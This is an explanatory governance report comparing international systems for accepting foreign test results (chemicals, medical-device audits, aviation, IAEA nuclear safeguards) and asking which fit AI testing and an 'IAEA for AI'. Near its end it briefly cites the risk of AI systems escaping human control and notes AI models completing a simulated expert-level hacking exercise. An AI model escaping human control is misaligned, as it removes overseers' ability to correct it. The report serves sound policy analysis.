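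Redactions need their own rule, since readers cannot judge the importance of a passage they cannot see. METR has a workable approach. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing redacted from the public version was important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's own risk reports, it published both its original and its updated review and explained how they differed. Before its members agree to test a model, a joint team could ask for the right to say whether redactions matter to its conclusions, the right to publish and explain changes to its review, and a fixed limit on any delay.

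## Getting one country's test results accepted in another

A regulator can read another country's test report and still order the test again. Before relying on the report, it usually wants to know what method the testers used, and to have some reason to believe that they followed it and that the result will hold for its own population. Regulators of chemicals, medical devices and aircraft have each found a way to meet these conditions. Their systems differ mainly in how much the receiving country agrees to accept.

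### Data, judgements and licences

Suppose the scan reader finds 90 of 100 confirmed tumours in the first country's hospital. If the second country's regulator accepts the data, it accepts that the figure was properly measured and decides for itself whether 90% is good enough. If it accepts a judgement of conformity, it also accepts someone else's finding that the company meets a particular requirement. If it accepts the licence, the first country's permission to sell applies in the second country too, without a separate decision by the second regulator.

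Officials often call all three "mutual recognition", so a minister may announce that products tested abroad can be sold at home even though the regulators have only agreed to read each other's data.

### Test data on chemicals

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system covers only data. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has a laboratory study the pesticide's effects under OECD Test Guidelines, which set out the method for each kind of study. The laboratory must also follow Good Laboratory Practice, rules for planning, recording and archiving a study so that an outsider can reconstruct it. Government inspectors visit the laboratory to check that it follows these rules.

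If the laboratory meets these conditions, the other countries in the system must accept its data. The obligation comes from a 1981 OECD Council decision that binds member states, and a second Council act in 1989 dealt with the inspections. Six non-members have also joined: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa. Each country still makes its own assessment of the pesticide and may ban it even if a neighbour allows it.

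According to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), its chemicals safety programme saves more than €309 million a year. Almost all of this comes from tests that companies do not have to repeat, and pesticides account for about two-thirds. Companies bring out 11 new pesticides a year, spend €21.5 million testing each one, and sell it in 3.5 regions of the world on average, which is 2.5 regions beyond the first. From a survey of the industry, the OECD estimates that without the system they would have to repeat 35% of the tests in each further region:

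11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 35% = €206.9 million a year

Similar calculations give €61.3 million for biocides, such as disinfectants, and €44.7 million for new industrial chemicals. Some smaller items bring the total to €317.9 million, from which the OECD deducts €8.4 million for its secretariat and national delegates' time and travel.

The 35% is the least certain figure in the calculation, because nobody can observe how many tests would be repeated without the system. The OECD considers it cautious, because it implies that countries would accept 65% of the data even if the laboratories had used unfamiliar methods. The cost estimate also leaves out what governments spend on inspecting laboratories. But halving the share of repeated tests would still leave savings of more than €150 million, so the system appears to pay for itself.

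The OECD also estimated the savings from using another country's review, which is a step towards sharing judgements. A government that starts from another country's review of the same pesticide, written in a common format, saves about half the staff time. That time is worth €2.2 million a year, about 1% of what companies save on pesticide tests. Where tests are expensive and reviews are cheap, countries can get nearly all the savings without accepting each other's judgement. Companies get nearly all of these savings, which is an argument for charging them part of the cost.

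### One audit for five device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US use an outside auditor's judgement. The auditor examines the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing products, controlling production and handling complaints. The auditor does not measure how accurate a particular device is.

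The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes the audit process. The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the five regulators have recognised. The auditors follow a fixed sequence of tasks covering an international standard and the extra requirements of each country where the manufacturer sells. They grade every fault from 1 to 5 and share the results with the regulators. A full audit is followed by two smaller yearly ones, and then the cycle repeats.

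The manufacturer chooses and pays its own auditor, which is a weakness. The regulators therefore check the auditors' work every year, visiting their head offices and observing audits without taking part. The regulators recognise auditors jointly, so one decision counts in all five countries.

What the regulators do with an audit report is up to each of them.

| Country | How it uses the report | What it keeps for itself |
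|---|---|---|
| Canada | Requires the certificate for a licence in all but the lowest risk class | The licence |
| US | In place of routine inspections | Inspections before approval or after a suspected problem |
| Brazil | Can replace its own factory inspection for higher-risk devices | A new inspection if the manufacturer failed the last one |
| Japan | Can replace a site visit or much of the paperwork | The right to visit anyway |
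| Australia | As part of the evidence for approval | The decision on what other evidence it needs |

This freedom probably explains much of the programme's appeal, because a regulator can join without giving up any of its decisions. The programme still needs a basis in national law. For example, an Australian Government (2025) instrument defines an authorised auditor by reference to the five regulators' joint council.

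Australia goes further in a separate scheme, relying on approvals by comparable foreign regulators but selecting some applications for closer review. *Regulatory update from Australia* (Duffy, 2026) lists what can trigger a review, including the kind of device, problems reported after it went on sale, and the manufacturer's record. A regulator can therefore accept foreign approvals in general and still check the doubtful ones.

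The audit programme's membership is growing slowly. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists seven affiliates besides the five full members, and Taylor (2025) reported in *Asia-Pacific Roundup* that Malaysia became another affiliate in September 2025. The UK and South Korea have expressed interest in full membership, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026). The EU participates only as an observer.

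### Audits of states in aviation

Aviation is the main example of countries accepting each other's licences. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state recognises the pilot licences and airworthiness certificates of the country where an aircraft is registered, provided that country's requirements meet international minimum standards. This is safe only if the issuing country supervises its airlines properly, so ICAO audits countries' supervision.

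ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* divides a country's oversight into eight elements, including aviation law, trained staff, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. ICAO used 790 questions in its audits from 2022 to 2024. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that auditors mark as satisfactory. The country can raise its score later by fixing a fault and showing ICAO the evidence.

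ICAO used to audit every country once in each six-year cycle. *A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010) explained that this was costly and treated all countries alike. Since 2013 ICAO has monitored countries continuously, and it plans visits according to risk.

Across 159 countries, the average ICAO audit score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Countries do better at passing laws than at acting on them, averaging 78% for primary legislation and 57% for resolving safety problems. In western and central Africa, the averages are 83% and 36%. Scores also change between audits, so an old certificate would be a poor guide to many of these countries' current performance. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same countries, it found 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15 points.

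Individual states, not ICAO, keep foreign airlines out of their airspace, sometimes on the basis of their own inspections. When the US aviation regulator downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add any until 2023. The airlines lost business because of their government's shortcomings, which gave them a strong reason to press it to improve.

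Fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began in 1999. ICAO attributes this partly to the audits and partly to better technology and other safety measures, but its comparison of actual with projected accidents cannot show how much each contributed.

### What a joint sandbox could support

A joint sandbox could support the first kind of acceptance, some of the second and none of the third.

| What the second country accepts | Working example | For the scan reader | Can a joint sandbox support it? |
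|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Chemicals | Numbers of tumours found and missed | Yes, with an agreed method and records that both regulators can check |
| A judgement of conformity | Device audits | A finding that the company retests properly after retraining | Only for requirements that both countries share |
| A licence | Aviation | Permission to sell | No, because a sandbox does not issue one |

The two regulators in the sandbox have an advantage over regulators who receive chemical data, because they wrote the testing plan together and saw the test. A third country has only the documents, so it would need something like the laboratory inspections. AI testing has no comparable system for inspecting the hospitals and companies that run the tests.

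An exit report would be more useful abroad if it separated the data from the regulator's conclusions. A second country could then use the counts, the test method and the software's version number even if it disagreed with the regulator about whether the product was good enough.

The savings would be much smaller than for pesticides. If the scan reader's test cost €400,000 and the second country would otherwise repeat 35% of it, accepting the data would save €140,000. A system that cost as much to run as the OECD's programme would need about 60 such products a year to break even, but the UK's AI Airlock has admitted 11 innovators since 2024. Two regulators would do better to agree in their testing plan to accept the data than to build a permanent system for accepting it.

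### Certifying a country's oversight of AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed applying the aviation approach to AI. They call it jurisdictional certification because a new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than firms or models. It would check whether a country had written international minimum standards into its law and could enforce them. They focus mainly on frontier models but think the approach could apply more widely.

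Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to it. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified partner would risk losing its own certificate. States usually hope that others will punish a rule-breaker so that they don't have to. Under this condition, they would punish it by default and would have to change the rules to stop. But Trager and colleagues concede that if a few large markets left, others might follow.

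National regulators would continue to supervise the firms, so international staff would not see most trade secrets. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf. The International AI Agency proposed in 2025 would work in much the same way.

Trade restrictions are harder to apply to AI than to aviation, where an airport can turn away an aircraft. A customs officer cannot see which AI model helped design a car, and users can often reach a foreign model through a web browser. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. They also note that powerful states' interests conflict more sharply in AI than in aviation.

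To show that such systems work, they point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers. This decline supports international aviation standards in general, but it is little evidence for auditing countries, which ICAO began only in 1999.

### Where AI differs from chemicals and aircraft

ICAO's questions are based on decades of technical standards, and the OECD issued about 45 new test guidelines and revised 51 others in roughly a decade. AI has no comparable standards or test guidelines, as became clear when the national institutes' mathematics scores did not match.

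Trager and colleagues would wait for enough agreement on minimum standards before certifying anyone. An auditor can check a regulator's staff, powers and enforcement record without settling how to test a model, but a well-run regulator that used a poor test would still pass. Agreeing on test methods for one use at a time would be better. Two regulators could fairly easily agree on how to count the tumours that software misses, because doctors can often confirm a tumour with a biopsy. They would find it much harder to agree on what counts as a harmful answer from a chatbot.

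Unlike pesticides, AI systems also change after testing, so data on the scan reader's third version do not show how the fourth performs. Regulators can deal with this by approving in advance a plan for what the company may change and how it must retest, which device regulators call a predetermined change control plan. *MDSAP in 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that the single audit programme added checks on these plans in February 2026. The second country could then accept data on the version tested and an auditor's judgement on how the company handles later ones. Device audits may therefore be a better model for AI than the chemicals system, although auditors normally come once a year and the company may release several versions in between. A plan also gives little protection if the product runs on another company's model, which may change without warning.

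The hardest problem is that an AI system's performance depends on the people and the language it is used with. Suppose tumour-detection software finds 90% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans in both countries. The first country uses it in specialist clinics, where 5% of patients have a tumour, and the second uses it in screening, where 1% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | Screening |
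|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tumour | 50 | 10 |
| Tumours found | 45 | 9 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 8% |

Even with identical error rates, a radiologist in the screening programme would see eleven false alarms for every real tumour. If the second country also has older scanners, the error rates may change too. Certification would not solve this, because even an excellent regulator in the first country has not tested the software on the second country's patients. Differences in language cause the same problem for chatbots.

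Instead of repeating the whole test, the second country could accept the foreign data and add a small test of its own on stored scans. If the software found 90 of 100 confirmed tumours in that test, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. A test of that size would very probably reveal a fall in the detection rate to 70%, but it could easily miss a fall to 87%. For a tool that only assists a radiologist, that risk may be acceptable if it avoids a second full trial.

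### Mapping one rulebook onto another

Countries with different rules can at least find out where those rules require the same evidence. Through the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, the OECD invites organisations that develop or use advanced AI to publish an account of how they manage its risks. In June 2026 the French group CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the framework with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models.

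*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that EU requirements cover 80% of the questions in the Hiroshima reporting framework, and that 58% of those covered show strong or partial alignment. About 46% of all the questions therefore align at least partly. A company that has already gathered evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in its Hiroshima report.

Reuse is less valuable in the other direction. A Hiroshima report is a company's own account, not backed by a regulator or an inspected laboratory, and publishing it does not oblige any authority to accept its contents. The mapping helps with differences between rulebooks, but not with test methods, retraining or local populations.

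European device officials are comparing the single audit programme with the EU's own device rules and developing one report template for both. This could lead to wider acceptance of the programme's audits, but according to Chen, notified bodies do not yet accept them in place of their own. MedTech Europe, which represents the industry, expects the work to take time and has asked manufacturers to let European regulators observe combined audits. Observation matters because comparing the rules can show that they have the same requirements, but not whether auditors check them carefully. Faveri and colleagues also put trust before integration in their roadmap for governments, scheduling verification systems for months 24 to 48 and cross-border integration for months 36 to 60.

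The two regulators of the scan reader could do a smaller mapping in a few weeks. Where both countries require the same evidence, such as the number of missed tumours, one set of data is enough. Where the second country also requires something else, perhaps results by age group, the company can add it to the testing plan before the trial begins. Where the results depend on local patients or scanners, the second hospital has to run its own test.

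## How the International Atomic Energy Agency checks, reviews and assists states

Regulators of chemicals, medical devices and aircraft mostly deal with foreign governments that want to be believed, but the IAEA also deals with governments that may be hiding something. Treaties give its inspectors the right to investigate. Besides inspecting, the agency writes safety standards, reviews national regulators and runs aid projects.

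### Help in return for inspection

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in July 1957. Under this arrangement, countries with nuclear technology would help others use it for electricity, medicine and farming. Countries that received help would let inspectors check that they were not using it for military purposes.

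Inspections under the Statute covered only projects that the agency assisted or that states chose to submit. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, extended the agency's right of inspection to all of a country's civilian nuclear material. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they keep their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

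The IAEA's 182 member states meet each September in the General Conference, which approves the budget and elects most of the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 members, meets about five times a year and decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. It takes most decisions by simple majority, and no country has a veto. The director general, Rafael Grossi, leads a staff of about 2,500 but cannot take on major new work on his own authority. When a deal between the US and Iran seemed close in June 2026, he told reporters he would have to ask the Board for permission to verify it, according to Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026).

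*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. The secretariat had asked for an increase to match inflation, but member states refused. Verification gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating part of the budget, while safety and security together get €42.8 million. The agency puts its total resources at €759 million, including €187.6 million of activities that still need donors. The regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements to the inspectors' equipment and methods depend increasingly on extra contributions, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing capabilities for nuclear verification*.

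The agency expects about €129 million in 2026 for its aid programme, which it calls technical cooperation and which supports projects such as cancer treatment and food safety. Every member can apply, including those that have refused the stricter inspections introduced in the 1990s. Aid therefore depends less on accepting inspections than Eisenhower's proposal suggests. It probably does more to keep poorer countries in the agency than to reward good behaviour.

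### What the state declares and what inspectors can measure

The IAEA applies safeguards under agreements with individual states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty voluntarily place selected facilities under safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspection only of particular items.

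The state then declares its nuclear material to the agency, keeps accounts of it, reports changes, and supplies the design of each facility so that inspectors know where material could leave. Under the original rule, a state could wait to supply a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The revised rule requires the first design information as soon as the government decides to build.

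Inspectors check the accounts by counting, weighing and sampling nuclear material. They look for the loss of a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Take a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel and handles 8,000 kg a year, about the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho. At the end of the year, inspectors compare what went in with what came out and what remains. If their measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty in the comparison is:

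8,000 kg × 1% = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

Nobody can account for 80 kg by measurement alone. A shortfall of that size could mean that someone has taken enough material for ten bombs, or that nothing is missing.

Inspectors are very unlikely to detect a smaller theft. If the 1% is a standard deviation and they accept no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would raise the alarm only for a shortfall above about 132 kg. If someone had removed 8 kg of plutonium, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if none were missing. To have a 95% chance of detecting that removal, the inspectors would have to reduce the uncertainty to about 0.03%.

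Monthly measurement helps detect a sudden theft. One per cent of a month's plutonium is less than 7 kg, so the chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg in that month rises to about one in three. Monthly measurement does little to detect someone who takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month for a year.

For this reason inspectors also monitor the material between measurements. They put seals on containers, and if a seal is intact on the next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record the places where someone could move material. The seals and cameras together give the agency an unbroken record of where the material has been, which it calls continuity of knowledge. If that record is broken, inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

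During a visit, inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, check the seals and recordings, take samples, and look for changes to the building that the design information doesn't show. The IAEA reports that they carried out more than 3,000 such activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

All of these checks start from what the state has declared, and in Iraq they missed a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha without reporting a serious problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to admit inspectors with much wider powers. They discovered the programme, parts of which had been running at Tuwaitha in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

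The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997 to close this gap. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its manufacture of sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples. A few particles of enriched uranium on a wall can reveal work that the state did not declare.

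Saudi Arabia's case shows the difference that the protocol makes. The country has a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. A proposed safeguards text negotiated with the US would let inspectors into any part of a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. It would give them no such access anywhere else, so this inspection right would not expose a secret plant elsewhere in the country. Grossi nevertheless found the text "very satisfactory", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. At the time, he was running for UN secretary-general and needed the US not to oppose him.

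States choose whether to adopt the protocol. It was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements by the end of June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A government with something to hide can decline, but other states then know that the agency's assurances about that country are weaker.

### Judging a state as a whole

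With this extra information, the agency now assesses a country as a whole instead of one plant at a time. A team of specialists works out every route the country could take to get material for a bomb, whether by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one, and estimates how long each would take. The plutonium route, for example, would take longer for a country that has a reactor but must first build a plant to extract the plutonium.

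The agency classes a route as near-term if it would take two years or less, and long-term if it would take five or more. It carries out more frequent and intensive checks on shorter routes and on those that involve highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The team also draws on work at headquarters, such as satellite image analysis.

Under this method, two states with the same agreement can receive different numbers of inspections. Some governments, including Russia's, worried that the agency would use it to treat countries unequally. At the member states' request, the secretariat explained the approach at length in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The agency says differences in treatment follow from technical capability, the type of agreement and its earlier findings, which it assesses by the same procedure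 everywhere.

By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied a more standardised version of the procedure to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. This should reassure governments that feared extra inspections. It is weaker evidence that the method directs effort to the right places, because the agency had designed the change to fit within its existing resources.

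The agency publishes its conclusions each year. Those for 2024 covered 190 states.

| Group of states | Number | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material was in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material was in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material was in peaceful use |
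| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under safeguards were in peaceful use |
| Five nuclear powers | 5 | Material in selected facilities was in peaceful use or properly withdrawn |
| States with an outdated protocol for small amounts of material | 15 | None |

The agency could therefore rule out secret material in only 75 states, fewer than half. The number was still 75 for 2025, with 63 evaluations unfinished, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Most of the remaining states have little or no nuclear industry, so the gap is less alarming than it looks.

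If a state will not answer the inspectors' questions, the director general reports it to the Board. The Board can find the state in non-compliance, and must then, under the Statute, report the finding to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also stop assistance to the state. The General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds majority if the Board recommends it. The IAEA cannot fine anyone or force its way into a building. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

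### Safety standards and reviews by invitation

Safeguards are meant to stop states from diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has much less authority over nuclear safety, which concerns accidents, because each government remains responsible for the safety of its own plants.

The agency's safety standards have three levels. The Safety Fundamentals set out ten principles, the Safety Requirements specify what regulators and operators should achieve, and more than a hundred Safety Guides recommend ways of achieving it. The standards bind the IAEA in its own work and states in any project it assists. A country that opens a radiotherapy centre with the agency's help, for example, has to follow them there. Otherwise, even the Safety Requirements don't bind member states, although many countries write the standards into national law.

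A government can also ask the IAEA to review its nuclear regulator. Since 2006 the main service of this kind has been the Integrated Regulatory Review Service. The regulator first assesses itself against the Safety Requirements. A team of senior regulators from other countries, with IAEA staff, then spends about two weeks reading documents, interviewing officials and watching the regulator's inspectors at work. The team makes recommendations where the regulator falls short of a requirement and suggestions where it could otherwise improve. A second team usually returns a few years later to see what has changed. Other missions examine power plants or emergency plans.

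The government decides whether to invite a review team and whether to act on its advice. A team that reviewed Japan in 2007 told it to clarify how two of its nuclear safety bodies divided their work. Japan set up an independent regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. The reviewers had identified part of the problem four years before the accident but could not make the government fix it. It is also unclear whether a better division of roles would have led to a higher sea wall.

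EU law obliges each member state to invite an international review of its nuclear regulator at least once every ten years. Governments also have practical reasons to accept a review. Grossi told reporters in June 2026 that nobody has confidence in a nuclear plant without the agency's reviews and safety checks. He was promoting his own organisation, but a country building its first reactor probably does find it easier to reassure its neighbours after a review.

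### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty negotiated after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and in force since 1996, makes one kind of peer review a legal duty. Its parties must submit reports on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants for peer review, normally every three years. They must also have a regulator that has adequate powers and staff and is separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

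Every party can read the others' reports and send written questions. The parties then meet in Vienna, where each presents its report to a group of other countries and answers questions in person. The IAEA provides the secretariat but does not inspect the plants or verify the reports. The discussions are confidential, and countries face no penalty for a poor report.

The parties designed the convention to work through incentives. An official who knows that thirty foreign regulators will read about an unresolved fault may try harder to fix it first. Confidentiality encourages frank answers but also protects governments from embarrassment at home, so the pressure comes almost entirely from other regulators.

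After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required stricter design standards and required states to improve older plants where practicable. The parties could not agree on it at a conference in 2015 and instead adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims. States have been much more willing to accept a duty to report and answer questions than a duty to upgrade their plants.

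### North Korea and Syria

North Korea's case shows that inspectors can detect a false declaration and still fail to stop a weapons programme. In 1992, soon after North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force, inspectors found that their samples did not match the amount of plutonium it said it had produced. The agency asked to examine two sites where waste might reveal the true amount. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council.

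A 1994 deal with the US froze North Korea's known plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009 and they have had no access since (Euronews, *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026).

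The agency now monitors North Korea mainly by satellite. In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that the country had extended its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Satellite images can show a new building but cannot measure the uranium inside it. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return to North Korea, "if and when requested", among the agency's priorities.

Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert in September 2007, and the agency learned only afterwards that it might have been a reactor. Syria, which had no Additional Protocol, let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, and then stopped cooperating with the agency on the matter. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor, and the Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

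Progress came after the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and its successor agreed to cooperate, although the inspectors' legal rights were much the same under both governments. UN News' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grossi cited Syria as a problem moving "from the column of concerning issues to the column of normalcy".

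These cases make the agency look worse than it probably is. If the fear of inspection persuades a government not to start a weapons programme, nobody records the success, so nobody can say how often this has happened.

### Iran, to November 2026

Iran has been the agency's hardest case since 2002, when an opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol. The US left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. It also stopped following the rule on early design information, which every other state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement follows.

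On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

| Date | Event | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israeli and US strikes | Inspections stop and all inspectors leave |
| September 2025 | Agreement in Cairo on how to resume | Visits to many undamaged facilities by mid-November |
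| 20 November 2025 | Board demands details of the uranium stockpile; Iran ends the Cairo agreement | Still none to the bombed facilities |
| 28 February 2026 | New US and Israeli strikes | Inspections stop again |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Routine inspection | Bushehr power plant only |
| 12–15 September 2026 | Routine inspection | Bushehr power plant only |
| 19 November 2026 | Western governments press Iran at the Board | None to the bombed facilities since June 2025 |

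Most of this chronology comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report that Grossi sent to the Board in June. The visits of autumn 2025 appear in his statement to the Board that November (IAEA, 2025). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the US, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

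The agency estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They have not seen Iran's stockpile for 17 months. In June, Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the bombed facilities (IAEA, 2026). The agency has not found that Iran diverted the uranium, but it cannot rule that out.

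Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the agency has never seen it. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the US threatens further attacks, and that information given to the agency might leak. It has some reason to worry, since a report locating its uranium would also help anyone planning a strike. The agency replies that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement, and Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

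The threat of attack does not fully explain Iran's refusals. In February 2026, before the second round of strikes, the agency offered to start by examining the Isfahan plant's design documents at an office in Tehran, but it still has not been able to do so. By June, Iran had also sent no information about any undamaged facility except Bushehr.

The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), called for access without delay and passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. A year after finding Iran in non-compliance, the Board had still not decided when to send the Security Council the formal report that the Statute requires, or what to include in it, though the Council already receives Grossi's regular reports. Britain, France and Germany had used a clause of the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions in September 2025, a step that Russia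 and China reject as invalid. Iran has kept the bombed facilities closed.

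## Which parts of the IAEA model fit AI testing

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are mostly thinking of the agency's inspectors. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Guterres and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have also called it a model.

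Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, was one of eight candidates for UN secretary-general. On 16 September 2026 she called for governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reported that she also wanted the US and China to agree on the technology's future. Her call shows how seriously she takes the danger, but she named no agency, treaty or inspection scheme that officials could set up.

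An agency that inspects AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material makes sense only if four things are true:

1. AI poses a danger that crosses borders, and governments agree on what it is.
2. Dangerous AI depends on something scarce that inspectors can count.
3. States will admit inspectors because they get something in return.
4. States that break the rules will face consequences.

### A danger that governments agree on

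Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together against a threat only after they agree on what it is and that it is credible. He thought that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, pointed out that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, but there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They worried that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing to minorities and people in developing countries.

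The evidence has changed since 2023. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AI models can now complete it if they have enough computing power while they work. Hacking crosses borders easily, so governments have a shared danger to discuss even if they doubt that AI could cause extinction.

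Stewart's point about agreement has held up better. Neither the US nor China backed September's Call for Control. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sees more common ground than this suggests. He writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build, so states could negotiate minimum standards on those risks alone. He accepts that such standards might cover only the worst dangers.

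### Something scarce to count

A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both leave traces that inspectors can measure. Afina and Lewis argue that AI is essentially software and leaves nothing comparable. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the same objection in economic terms in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Controls work when suppliers can withhold an input that nobody can replace, and they think AI has no such input.

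Supply monitoring is the part of the IAEA model that fits AI best, because AI needs advanced chips. Brundage considers chips easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The International AI Agency described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would also rest on control of computing power. Outsiders can already estimate some chip shipments and data centre capacity without a right to inspect sites. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest and that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026.

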